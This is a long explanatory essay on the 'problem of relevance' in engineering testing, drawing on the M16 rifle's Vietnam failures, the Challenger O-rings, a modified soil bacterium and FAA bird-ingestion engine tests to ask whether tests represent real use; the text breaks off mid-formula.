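# The Problem of Relevance: Whether Engineering Tests and Models Match the Conditions of Real Use

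## What does it mean to ask whether a test is relevant?

The problem of relevance is the difficulty of knowing whether a test or model matches real use in every respect that affects the result. It arises when people have to judge a machine before they can see it in use, as regulators do with a new airliner, generals with a missile, and, more recently, developers with an AI system. A careful test that anyone can reproduce may still give a wrong forecast because it omits some condition of real use.

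In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer gives the example of army rifles. An army usually estimates how reliable its rifles are from how often they have failed, assuming that they will continue to be made and used in the same circumstances. Those circumstances changed when American infantry began fighting in Vietnam. The climate was humid and norms of discipline were shifting, so much of the reliability data no longer held.

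Downer does not name the rifle, but the obvious candidate is the M16, an automatic rifle that the Army adapted from a commercial design. Its failures in Vietnam led to a Congressional inquiry in 1967. The M16's history supports him, though the rifle had little past use to count, so the Army had to rely on tests. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) counts about 250 tests. Only two took place in a tropical environment, the only kind in which soldiers had used the rifle in combat.

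Complaints mounted in late 1966. The worst fault was failure to extract, in which the spent cartridge case stuck in the chamber and the soldier had to clear it before he could fire again. A technical team that went out that October found carbon in the chambers, oil and grit in the magazines, magazines overloaded with 21 rounds, and worn extractors that nobody had replaced. Cleaning equipment and manuals were scarce, and many officers knew little about the weapon. So both of Downer's factors appear in the record, if "discipline" covers training and upkeep.

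Downer leaves out another factor, the ammunition. In 1964 the Army approved a different propellant, ball powder, which drove the rifle's mechanism faster than its specification allowed and made it malfunction more often. The manufacturer, Colt's, kept using the older powder in its acceptance tests. About 89 million of the roughly 99 million rounds that troops in Vietnam had fired by September 1966 contained ball powder. Colt's officials had told the Army that more than half of the rifles would fail the rate-of-fire test if they had to pass it with both powders. A House subcommittee reported these findings, and Army reviewers agreed with them, though they rejected several of its others.

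People still disagree about which difference did the most harm. In its first surveys, the Army blamed poor cleaning. Christopher Bartocci, writing in *Small Arms Review*, puts most of the blame on the lack of chrome plating in the chamber, and according to HistoryNet, unplated chambers corroded in the heat and damp however often soldiers cleaned them. (HistoryNet also dates the first cleaning instructions to mid-1967, which looks wrong because the Army reviewers list several from late 1966.) The reviewers accepted that the powder was a major contributor to the total number of malfunctions, but not that it explained the stuck cases. These people had the failed rifles to examine, while a tester in 1963 would have had to predict which differences would matter.

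### What a test stands for

A test is a trial of a system, or part of it, under conditions arranged to learn how it will perform. A model is a description, usually mathematical, that engineers use to calculate performance instead of observing it. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which people actually use the system, including its surroundings, users, age and upkeep. Monsoon rain and grit in a gun's magazine are both examples. Representativeness is the degree to which a test resembles operating conditions in the respects that matter.

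The difficulty lies in the phrase "in the respects that matter." Statisticians met a version of it when they first proposed to study a population through a sample. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe an early ideal of a sample that would match its population on every variable at once. They point out that this is impossible, because nobody can check every variable and the sample would also have to match on every combination of variables. Survey statisticians got around this by selecting people at random, with known probabilities, so that the sample tends to resemble the population even on variables nobody thought to measure.

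Engineers can use that method only in part. They can pick rifles at random from a production line, but they can't sample next year's weather, ammunition and recruits in the same way, because no list of these exists. They therefore have to decide which conditions of use matter and reproduce those in the test.

A test's relevance also depends on the question it is used to answer. The same test can be well suited to finding weaknesses but useless for predicting how often they will appear. The U.S. Army reviewers wanted more tests under the harshest conditions a rifle could tolerate, because such tests expose faults that engineers can then correct. In the same passage, they warned against using the results to estimate reliability in the field.

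According to Downer, to know that a test gives accurate information, testers must determine whether it mimics the real world closely enough in all the ways that matter. This may require an endless number of judgments, and testers have no rigorous way to check that each one is right or that none are missing.

The rifle's testers went wrong on both counts. In the spring of 1964 they compared powders without measuring how fast the mechanism cycled, which the new powder turned out to change. Later, at least some people knew about the difference. Colt's had reported it that March, but the Army's project manager for rifles misjudged its importance and attributed the trouble to quality control in manufacture.

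The same question applies to models. Downer gives the standard calculation for a system with a spare. If each of two identical units has a probability of 0.0001 of failing over some period, and they fail independently, then the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes independence. To find out whether two units that share a hot compartment and a maintenance crew do fail independently, engineers have to examine the compartment and the crew.

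Downer says that philosophers sometimes use the phrase "problem of relevance." In an earlier essay on aircraft engines, *Epistemological Chicken* (2009), he credits it to epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge. He names no earlier user in either text. He later used the phrase in a chapter title in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024).

The idea behind the problem of relevance comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field in which sociologists, historians and others examine how scientists and engineers come to know what they claim to know. Downer works in this field and draws on earlier STS writers, including Brian Wynne, Harry Collins, Trevor Pinch and Donald MacKenzie, who studied engineering practice closely and repeatedly found doubts about what its tests implied for the real world.

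### Three doubts about one result

People may distrust a test result for different reasons. They may think there were too few trials, so the result could be due to chance (sampling error), or that someone else running the same test would get a different result (a failure of reproducibility). To question a test's relevance is to doubt that its conditions match those of real use, even if the result is sound and repeatable.

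Suppose a firm makes valves for water heaters and tests them by opening and closing each one a thousand times in filtered water. The firm knows neither failure rate, but 1% of the valves stick in filtered water and 5% stick over the same number of cycles in the hard water its customers have.

The firm tests 100 valves and one sticks. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of failure rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. To narrow that range, the firm tests 10,000 valves, and 100 stick. The estimate is still 1%, but the interval now runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. A second laboratory repeats the work on another 10,000 valves, also in filtered water, and 104 stick. The firm has now dealt with sampling error and has good evidence of reproducibility, but its customers' valves still stick at a rate of 5%.

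The algebra is short. Let *e* be the share of valves that stuck in the test, *t* the true rate in filtered water and *u* the true rate in use. The error in the forecast splits into two parts:

*e* − *u* = (*e* − *t*) + (*t* − *u*)

The typical size of the first part is √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of valves in the test. This is about one percentage point with 100 valves and a tenth of a point with 10,000. The second part is minus four points and does not depend on *n*, so further trials will not reduce it. In one way the larger test left the firm worse off, because its narrower interval excludes the true rate in use, which the interval from the first hundred valves included.

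The doubts can still help explain each other, because a result sometimes fails to repeat due to a condition that nobody had listed. If the second laboratory had filled its tanks with hard tap water, it would have found about 500 stuck valves, and the two laboratories might have blamed each other for careless work.

All three doubts apply to the M16. In a large comparison of small arms in 1965 and 1966, testers used a sample of two rifles to try the M16 in mud, extreme temperatures and other adverse conditions. In four of the nine trials, one of the two had already shown a consistently high rate of failures to eject. The U.S. Army reviewers thought the results could give only an indication of performance, "and even then without great assurance". They also found that some of the 250 tests had conflicting results, and that testers with the same purpose had not always followed the same procedure.

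At the factory, Colt's test-fired every rifle and put 6,000 rounds through one from each production lot. The reviewers still concluded that these firings did not indicate how the rifle would perform in the hands of troops. Doubling the number of rounds would not have taught Colt's any more about its performance in Vietnam.

### Control and realism

A second Army study from the same summer shows how much the setting matters. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) compares the average number of rounds the rifle fired per malfunction across five sources.

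| Setting | Rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Factory acceptance firing | 1,922 |
| Factory endurance test | 3,040 |
| Troop training in the United States | 2,293 |
| Field test in Panama, January 1968 | 296 |
| Reports from South-East Asia | 12,400 |

The Panama test was meant to simulate conditions in South Vietnam as closely as possible, and its rifles averaged about a tenth as many rounds per malfunction as those in the endurance test. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the endurance figure comes from ball powder alone, while the Panama figure includes both powders. With ball powder only, the Panama rifles averaged 512 rounds per malfunction, about a sixth of the endurance figure. Some of the remaining gap probably arose because the endurance rifles had already passed the acceptance firing and the contractor adjusted them during the test. Bruno and colleagues concluded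 that the endurance procedure's results did not represent the rifle's performance in the field.

The Panama results also varied by terrain. The M16 fired more rounds before its first malfunction in the rain forest than in swamp, in dust, or on the beach, with its salt spray and sand. This measure would probably miss slow corrosion of the chamber, so the results don't rule out the climate as a cause of malfunctions. But they do suggest that a tester who set out to copy "tropical" conditions would still have had to choose which terrain to copy.

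If the Army had done all its testing in places like Panama, it would have lost much of the control that allows a tester to learn from a test. In a factory, a tester can count every round, hold the ammunition and the temperature steady, change one part and see what happens. But each of these steps also removes something that soldiers will meet later. Downer describes this trade-off as gaining intelligibility at the risk of losing applicability, and observes that a very simplified test would produce many excellent measurements that meant almost nothing.

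Making a test more realistic can also make its results harder to observe and interpret. In field experiments at Fort Ord in California, the U.S. Army reviewers note, the monitors could not observe every round because interfering with the natural flow of the exercise might have distorted the results. In Panama, the testers fired ordinary and tracer bullets in an order that left Bruno and colleagues no effective way to separate the effects of the two.

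Actual service in the war zone, which is as realistic as a setting can be, gave the best figure in the table, about forty times the figure from Panama. This would mean that the rifle was far more reliable in South-East Asia than on the factory's own range only if soldiers there reported every malfunction, an assumption that Bruno and colleagues call questionable.

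## Why can no test be shown to include everything that matters?

After the Panama trial, the Army could have added swamp, dust and salt spray to every later test of the M16. That would have covered the conditions its testers knew about, but they still couldn't have shown that no other conditions mattered. Downer and other sociologists argue that no tester can show this.

### A bacterium in sterile soil

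Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, uses a bacterium to illustrate the difficulty. In the late 1990s a German biotech company added a gene to *Klebsiella planticola*, a common species that helps dead plants decompose, so that it would turn plant material into alcohol. The company wanted farmers to feed the modified bacterium, called SDF20, the crop waste they usually burned, sell the alcohol, and spread the leftover sludge as fertilizer.

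Researchers in Oregon noticed that the sludge still contained live SDF20. When they added it to soil samples containing wheat plants, the plants died within two weeks because the bacteria had interacted with other organisms in the soil. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not have found this effect in its initial tests because it had used sterile soil, which has no such organisms.

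The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, went further in testimony to a royal commission in New Zealand in 2001. She said the EPA had approved field trials, and that SDF20 could easily have spread around the world and devastated crops. A group of scientists replied that the EPA had never formally approved the trials, that her paper contained a wrong citation, and that her testimony went beyond the published evidence. Ingham withdrew the claim about approval, corrected the citation and accepted that her fears went beyond what she had observed.

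Downer still thinks she had good grounds for concern, partly because the natural bacterium lives almost everywhere. He finds it plausible that the EPA could have allowed a disaster by following its own procedures. But the wheat experiments didn't show SDF20 spreading, or harming a field. Inferring what would happen on the world's farmland from laboratory soil samples is the same kind of inference the EPA made, but a larger one. The safer conclusion is that tests in sterile soil would have missed an effect that appeared in living soil.

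SDF20 is also a fairly easy case, because anyone who works with soil knows that it is full of microbes. By Downer's own account, the EPA paid little attention to the wider ecosystem because its procedures were based on assumptions better suited to chemicals than to living things. Better procedures would have caught this omission, but it is much harder to guard against a factor that nobody has yet connected with the result.

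### The argument in steps

Downer's general claim is that the factors that might matter to a test are potentially infinite, while testers can control only a finite number. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Every test differs from the use it stands for in indefinitely many respects.
2. Some of those differences affect the result, and most do not.
3. Testers have to decide which ones do, and for this they rely on theory and experience.
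4. They can check that decision only by running further tests or by putting the machine into use.
5. A further test also differs from use in indefinitely many respects, so testers face the same decision again.
6. Use does give an answer, but only about the uses that have already happened, and too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand.
7. So nobody can show, before use, that a test includes everything that matters.

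Advising testers to choose the test most similar to real use gives them no guidance until someone says in what respect it should be similar. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman explains why in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). In a world with only three objects, A, B and C, where membership of any group of objects counts as a property, A and B share two properties, membership of {A, B} and membership of {A, B, C}. Each of the other pairs also shares two. In a world of *n* objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by that count alone, no two things are more alike than any others.

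In practice, different people choose to count different properties. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may group the bags by shape and color, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going.

Goodman had earlier found a similar difficulty with evidence, which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies to testing. Suppose that every emerald examined before some date is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue," meaning green if examined before that date and blue otherwise. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for the next emerald examined.

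Testers face more realistic versions of the grue puzzle. The valve firm's 10,000 trials in filtered water fit both "1% of these valves stick" and "1% of these valves stick in filtered water." Reynolds points out that, in tests of AI systems, adding more questions written to one narrow template may not help anyone choose between such descriptions.

### Which launches were alike?

In a 1993 essay on the sociology of testing, Trevor Pinch called the inference from performance in a test to performance in use "projection." It rests on a judgment that the two situations are similar. Pinch distinguished three kinds of testing. In prospective testing, engineers try out a technology before it enters use and project forward. In current testing, they monitor a technology already in use and project from their measurements to how it is working in general. In retrospective testing, usually after a failure,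 investigators try to recreate what happened and project backward.

One of his examples was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged these seals or leaked past them. Engineers had inspected the recovered boosters each time, so the flights also served as tests.

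The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA to wait. They expected the seals to be below 30°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and gas had blown past the seals on that flight. NASA officials pointed out that gas had also blown past the seals on a launch at 75°F.

If the two flights were alike, temperature didn't seem to be the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought they differed, because the cold flight left blacker soot and much more of it. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched.

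At a hearing two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, put it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. This retrospective test also needed a projection, from rubber in a glass of water to a joint in a rocket. Thiokol's engineers already knew that cold stiffened the rubber, but they had disagreed with NASA about whether this would matter in flight.

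The earlier launches better supported the view that cold made seal damage more likely. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the managers had compared only the flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the undamaged ones, it counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. All these flights took place before the disputed launch, but none was near 30°F, so either side's conclusion required a projection.

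Downer suggests that engineers could not have told in advance which of the shuttle's many small departures from prediction were dangerous. That seems too strong, because some engineers objected to launching *Challenger* and gave the right reason. The case is better evidence that people can disagree about which situations are similar than that they cannot know which are.

### Rules, agreement and practice

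If David Bloor is right, no rule can settle such disagreements in advance. Bloor, a sociologist of knowledge who drew on Wittgenstein, argued that the past uses of a word or rule never fully fix how it applies to the next case, so people have to make a fresh judgment each time. This view is called finitism. For example, an army can write a rule that a "tropical" rifle test must include beaches, but someone still has to decide which beaches count. Downer uses "finitism" more loosely, and traces the name to the finite number of factors that testers can control.

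Yet people accept most test results without any such argument. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in 1989 that neither logic nor reality was enough to explain this, and pointed to conventions shared by recognized experts about what counts as adequate testing. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, think that sociologists can no longer treat this acceptance as what needs explaining, now that so many people question expertise. Agreement among experts explains why they stopped looking for differences, but it isn't evidence that none remained.

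By contrast, Sims (1999) argues in *Concrete practices*, a study of an earthquake-engineering laboratory, that projection often depends more on practical work than on collective agreement about similarity. Testing changed how people used the technology through the movement of skilled people, materials and drawings between the laboratory, construction, universities and design offices.

This suggests that engineers can also make the conditions of use more like those of the test. The Army could have done so with the M16 by buying only the powder the rifle was designed for. That would have removed one difference between test and use without the need to predict its effect.

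### Checks that need checking

Harry Collins found that when people disagree about a test, running another may only shift the disagreement to the new test. In *Changing Order* (1985) he described the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed around 1970 to have detected with large aluminum bars. Other physicists built their own bars and found nothing. They could tell whether a detector worked only by whether it gave the right result, but they needed a working detector to know what the right result was. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress.

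Weber's critics tried to compare the detectors by feeding artificial pulses into them. Weber's way of analyzing the data was worse than theirs at detecting the pulses, and he replied that real gravitational waves might not look like them. So the check required another judgment, about whether the pulses were similar enough to real waves. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, later argued that the critics had nevertheless won for good reasons. For example, they had tried Weber's own kind of analysis on their data and still found no waves.

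Engineers usually have a check that Weber lacked, because people eventually use the machine. A soldier can tell that his rifle has jammed without a theory of detectors. This stops the regress, but only after the rifle has been issued, and armies can fail to record even these jams, as the doubtful figures from South-East Asia illustrate.

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a related difficulty, which he calls the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Scientists test suspected carcinogens on rats because testing them on people would be unethical. To know that rats are a good guide, the scientists need to know that the substance acts the same way in humans, but if they already knew that, they would not need to test it on rats. Trott reviews Steel's book at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

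Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of an experiment showing that, in one population, X causes Z and Z causes Y. A researcher who wants to apply the result to a second population might check that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But these two facts would already show that X causes Y in the second population, which makes the experiment in the first one redundant. Similarly, if an engineer could confirm that a test rig behaves like an aircraft only by finding out everything the aircraft does in flight, the rig test would be redundant.

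### What follows from the argument

This argument does not imply that a given test leaves out something important, or that people can learn nothing from it.

The steps support only the claim that nobody can show in advance that a test is complete. A tester may still have included everything that matters, through skill or luck. If all the valve firm's customers had soft, clean water, its test might have been adequate, though nobody could have proved it. To show that a test is incomplete, a critic has to name a missing factor and give evidence that it affects the result, as the researchers in Oregon did.

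Downer is usually careful to claim only that any test might be unrepresentative in some way its tester has not considered. But he also calls representativeness an "inherently imperfect and unknowable property," which is a stronger claim. A test always differs from real use, but perhaps only in ways that don't matter. And its representativeness is unknowable only if knowledge requires proof.

A little arithmetic shows how people can learn from a test that they can't prove relevant. Suppose engineers think a new valve design is as likely to be good as bad. If their test is relevant, every good design passes it and every bad one fails. They put the chance that it is relevant at 80%. If it isn't, nine designs in ten will pass every time, whatever their quality. So the chance of passing is:

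- for a good design, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98
- for a bad design, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

When a design passes, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.18), or about 84%. That is a useful gain, but the engineers cannot raise the probability further by repeating the same test. To become 99% sure, they would have to reduce their doubt about the test's relevance from 20% to about 1%, which would take different evidence, such as a trial in hard water. Their 80% confidence that the test is relevant is itself a judgment, and the argument is a reason to be modest about it.

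### Ruling out particular differences

Most differences between a test and real use cannot matter. Testers can dismiss differences such as the shoes people wear or the position of Jupiter without running a trial, because physics rules out whole classes of difference at once. The list they have to work through is therefore much shorter than the word "infinite" suggests, and the argument would be better without that word.

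A short list doesn't remove the problem, because the theory that produced it may be wrong. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give a medical example. Doctors believed that extra heartbeats raised the risk of sudden death after a heart attack and that certain drugs reduced these extra beats, so they inferred that the drugs would save lives. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

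Even when researchers know that a factor matters, they may not know how it acts in the new setting. Khosrowi imagines a school system in which extra lessons help students review what they learned in class, which increases the effect of schooling on their results. In another system, classmates look down on students who take extra lessons, and those students lose confidence. Khosrowi writes the effect of schooling as *b* + *gW*, where *W* is the amount of extra lessons and *g* is how much each unit adds to the effect. Suppose *b* is 5 and *W* is 3 in both systems. If *g* is 1 in the first system and −1 in the second, the effects are 8 and 2. A researcher who measured *W* in both systems but assumed that *g* was also 1 in the second would predict an effect of 8 there.

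In *Learning from Error*, Mayo (1996) replies more generally to this sort of skepticism, arguing that the mere logical possibility of a mistake is not enough to justify doubt. A critic needs specific grounds for thinking that such mistakes occur, go unnoticed, and get in the way of finding things out. Scientists can also look for particular errors. Mayo calls a test severe if it has an overwhelmingly good chance of revealing a specific error when it is present, but not otherwise. If a severe test does not reveal the error, scientists have good grounds for concluding that it is absent.

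One of her examples is the French physicist Jean Perrin, who studied Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Critics suggested that variations in temperature had produced his results. Perrin answered them without having to list every possible disturbance, by showing that such variations cause only a current in the liquid, which an observer can easily tell apart from the jiggling.

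The valve firm could do something similar by filling half its tanks with hard water. If the valves stuck equally rarely in both groups, it could stop worrying about hardness, at least for the number of cycles it had tested. Mayo's method is a good answer to the claim that people cannot learn from tests, and it also requires some work from critics.

But a severe test checks only for an error that someone has thought of. Mayo suggests keeping a list of past mistakes in a given type of inquiry. Such a list will help most with familiar kinds of machine. Testers also have to know that their detection method works in the conditions of use. A method that reliably finds cracks in clean metal samples may miss them under paint.

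### Is it only the problem of induction?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience can prove that the future will resemble the past. If the problem of relevance is just Hume's problem, it applies equally to whether a bridge will stand, whether bread will nourish us and whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and engineers may reasonably ignore it.

This objection has considerable merit. Downer himself connects his argument with a standard problem in the philosophy of knowledge, that evidence never fully determines which theory is right. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review for biologists, likewise notes that arguments from analogy share many of the difficulties of induction. No engineer could meet a demand for certainty. In their chapter on *Challenger*, Collins and Pinch say that it is wrong to criticize engineers by a standard of absolute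 certainty. *The Naked Launch*, a set of UNC Charlotte course notes on the chapter, quotes this remark and adds that anyone could reject every analogy as false by requiring the two things to be identical.

Still, the two problems differ in a way that matters in practice. Hume's doubt remains even if nothing seems to have changed since yesterday, whereas testers know that their test differs from real use because they made it different. In Downer's example, test pilots fly new aircraft without passengers because a safety test is supposed to leave out the actual hazard. Testers therefore have a definite reason to ask whether their changes affect the result.

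Engineers can also make progress on relevance, whereas nobody can on Hume's problem of induction. Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can support a projection, which are samples from the situation of interest, deliberate changes to features that might affect the result, background knowledge about which differences are plausible, and repetition in new settings. The Army's testers, for example, learned from their trial in Panama that the factory's endurance test was a poor guide.

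### Steel's way out of the circle

Steel thinks the extrapolator's circle can be escaped. His solution, comparative process tracing, is to learn how a process works in the test population and then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Researchers can often concentrate on stages close to the outcome, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens later.

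His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, which causes liver cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans, without giving anyone aflatoxin. They found that all three species process the poison similarly at first, but in a second phase mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model.

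Khosrowi points out that this case was easier than many because people had already eaten moldy food, and those exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer. They also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, so researchers had to find out whether aflatoxin was responsible for cases doctors had already seen. Someone predicting the effect of a new policy has no such cases, because nobody in the target population has experienced the policy. Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method will help with such predictions if researchers use only the statistical data that economists prefer, and suggests that they may also need qualitative evidence.

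An engineer with a new machine is usually in the harder position, but may be able to examine some parts of the process before use. For example, testers could have measured how fast the M16's mechanism ran with each powder without sending a rifle to Vietnam. They would have found one cause of malfunctions, but not chamber corrosion, which can trap a cartridge case whatever the mechanism's speed.

The method therefore depends on choosing the right stages to compare. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition program in Tamil Nadu, southern India, that gave mothers and young children extra food and advice. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged six months to two years. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect.

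A comparison of how children digested the food would probably have found little difference between the two places. It would have missed that families in Bangladesh often gave the food to other family members, or used it in place of meals the children would have had anyway. Men did the shopping there, and mothers-in-law ran many of the households, so the people the project advised often didn't make the decisions. Howick and colleagues conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation but not solve it.

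### Sampling situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a different remedy, which was to sample situations as well as people. Psychologists usually try to recruit a suitable range of people, but then give them whatever tasks the experimenter has devised. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (Hogarth, 2005) describes Brunswik's 1944 study of how well people judge sizes and distances. An assistant followed a student at Berkeley for four weeks as she went about her normal life. At irregular moments the assistant asked her to estimate the size and distance of an object she could see, and then measured both.

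The study had only one participant, so it could not show how well people in general judge distances. It did support conclusions about this student, because Brunswik sampled the situations she met almost at random. He did not need to decide beforehand which features of a scene affect people's judgments.

Sampling moments at random is the closest anyone has come to applying the survey statistician's method to circumstances as well as people, and engineers can use it for machines already in service. An army could inspect its rifles at random moments, wherever they happened to be, but it would need a large sample to catch rare conditions. Hogarth used mobile phones to collect about 1,200 decisions from 34 people at random moments. A random sample of that size has only about an 11% chance of including a situation that arises once in every 10,000 moments.

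Brunswik's method also requires a defined population of situations to sample from. Hogarth criticizes well-known decision-making experiments because the psychologists never specified which situations outside the laboratory their tasks represented. Brunswik could sample from the student's waking hours over four weeks, but the designers of a new rifle have no such population.

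## What does firing birds into a jet engine show about flight?

Jet engine designers have one advantage over rifle designers, because manufacturers have recorded thousands of cases of earlier engines sucking in birds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used such records to write a test that new engine designs must pass before airlines can use them. Downer's *Epistemological Chicken* is about this test.

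### The test and its rules

Engineers mount the engine on an outdoor stand and open the throttle until the tips of the large fan blades at the front move at close to the speed of sound. Then they fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. In 2009 Downer described three rounds: a single 4-pound bird (8 pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, and a volley of sixteen 3-ounce birds. An engine fails if it disintegrates, catches fire, throws fragments through its casing or will not shut down. After the smaller birds, it must also keep running for five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its output.

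Most of those figures come from rules that the FAA had already replaced. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012) traces the three weights to 1974 and the five minutes to 1984. In 2000 the FAA raised the maximum weight of flocking birds from 1.5 to 2.5 pounds for larger engines, raised the weight of the single large bird to as much as 8 pounds, and lengthened the run after ingestion to 20 minutes. It added a test for large flocking birds in 2007 and another for the engine's core in 2023. The current rule, *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion* (eCFR), contains five tests, and the birds used in them depend on the size of the engine's inlet.

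| Test | Birds | Speed of birds | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One, 4 to 8 lb | 200 knots | Create no hazard such as a fire; it may stop |
| Medium flock | One to seven, 0.8 to 2.5 lb | The most damaging speed in low flight | Lose no more than 25% of thrust and run for 20 minutes |
| Small flock | Up to 16, 3 oz | The same | The same |
| Large flocking bird (largest inlets only) | One, 4 to 5.5 lb | 200 knots | Keep at least half its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
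| Core | One, the heaviest from the medium flock | 261 knots for climb, or 209 for approach | Keep running; after the climb test, recover at least half its thrust |

In the first three tests, the engine starts at full takeoff power. Birds in a flock all arrive within about a second, and the engineers leave the throttle alone for two minutes. They then vary the power for another 18 minutes, much as a pilot would while returning to the airport.

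### Choosing the birds

The rule sets the birds' weights but not their species. According to Downer, testers use chickens because they are cheap, although chickens rarely enter jet engines outside of tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Making Sure Engines Win in Aerial Battles With Birds*, however, describes a Pratt & Whitney test that used an 8-pound turkey and four ducks.

Two birds of the same weight can still differ in shape and density. After a cormorant damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson blamed the bird for being "chunkier, meatier" than others. The airline is a weak source on damage to its own engine, but Downer adds that engineers have found that small changes in density affect the "slice mass," the amount of bird that each blade cuts off. The FAA also seems to think density matters, since its guidance to manufacturers, *AC 33.76-1B*, allows artificial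 birds only if they simulate a bird's mass, shape and density.

Pilots have also questioned the bird weights. In 1999 the Air Line Pilots Association, which then represented 53,000 pilots, called the FAA's proposed rule a step in the right direction. But Eschenfelder, writing for the association in *Letter to the FAA regarding modified standards for bird strike impacts*, objected that more accurate figures had superseded the FAA's data on bird weights.

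Downer reports that the FAA prefers freshly killed birds because a frozen one may contain ice if not fully thawed, or be too dry if thawed for too long. But Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane* describes General Electric firing four thawed geese into an engine for the Boeing 787, and the engine passed. The rule itself doesn't mention freezing.

The number of birds used in the test is harder to defend for small birds than for medium ones. Downer cites an airliner that left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, while the test uses at most sixteen small birds. Some of those starlings may not have entered an engine, but sixteen could still be too few. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (1998), its proposal for the 2000 rule, gives figures for one class of large engine. In 95% of encounters with flocks, an aircraft's engines together took in no more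 than three birds of 1.5 to 2.5 pounds, or two heavier ones. These figures exclude birds under one pound, such as starlings.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, massive flocks of birds caused several business jet accidents by blocking the engines' inlets. The FAA and the manufacturers concluded that stronger engines alone would not solve the problem, and campaigned for better bird control at airports and more awareness among pilots.

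### Worn engines and unlucky hits

Manufacturers test engines in good condition, but airlines fly them with nicks and dents that maintenance rules allow. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, asked the FAA to include such damage in the test. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007) rejects the idea because certification assesses an undamaged product as a baseline. The FAA argues that the test reproduces the most severe strikes on record, which leaves a margin for damaged blades in ordinary strikes. It bases this argument on the fleet's good record, not on a trial with damaged blades.

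If two birds hit the same blade during a test, the FAA can deem this "unrepresentative" and allow a retest, according to Downer. Manufacturers had told the FAA that they could not always spread the birds evenly across the fan, and that a double hit could make the test harsher than a typical random encounter.

If four birds arrive at random at a fan with 22 blades and each mainly hits one blade, the chance of a double hit, where at least two birds hit the same blade, is 1 − (21/22 × 20/22 × 19/22), or about 25%. Each bird actually hits several blades (the fan cut Pratt & Whitney's turkey into seven pieces), so some overlap is even more likely. The manufacturers can reasonably reply that four birds in one engine is already a rare event, but double hits are too common in such events to be called unrepresentative of them.

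### Is a faster bird worse?

Airliners are generally allowed to fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so critics ask why the FAA fires its large birds at 200 knots. The agency answers that a faster bird would often do less damage to the fan.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000) explains that a faster bird generally does more damage to a fixed part because it transfers more momentum. But birds do the most damage to a spinning blade at an intermediate speed. That speed depends on the blade's own speed and angle, and is between 150 and 220 knots for most conventional designs.

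A simplified calculation, which is not the FAA's own, shows how this can happen. A faster bird moves further into the fan before the next blade arrives, so each blade cuts a thicker slice, with a mass proportional to the bird's speed, *v*. But a faster bird also travels more nearly along the surface of the slanted blade, so it strikes a more glancing blow. If the blade moves at speed *u* and its surface is at an angle *β* to the engine's axis, the slice hits the surface at a speed of *u* cos *β* − *v* sin *β*. The blow, mass times speed, is therefore proportional to

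*v*(*u* cos *β* − *v* sin *β*)

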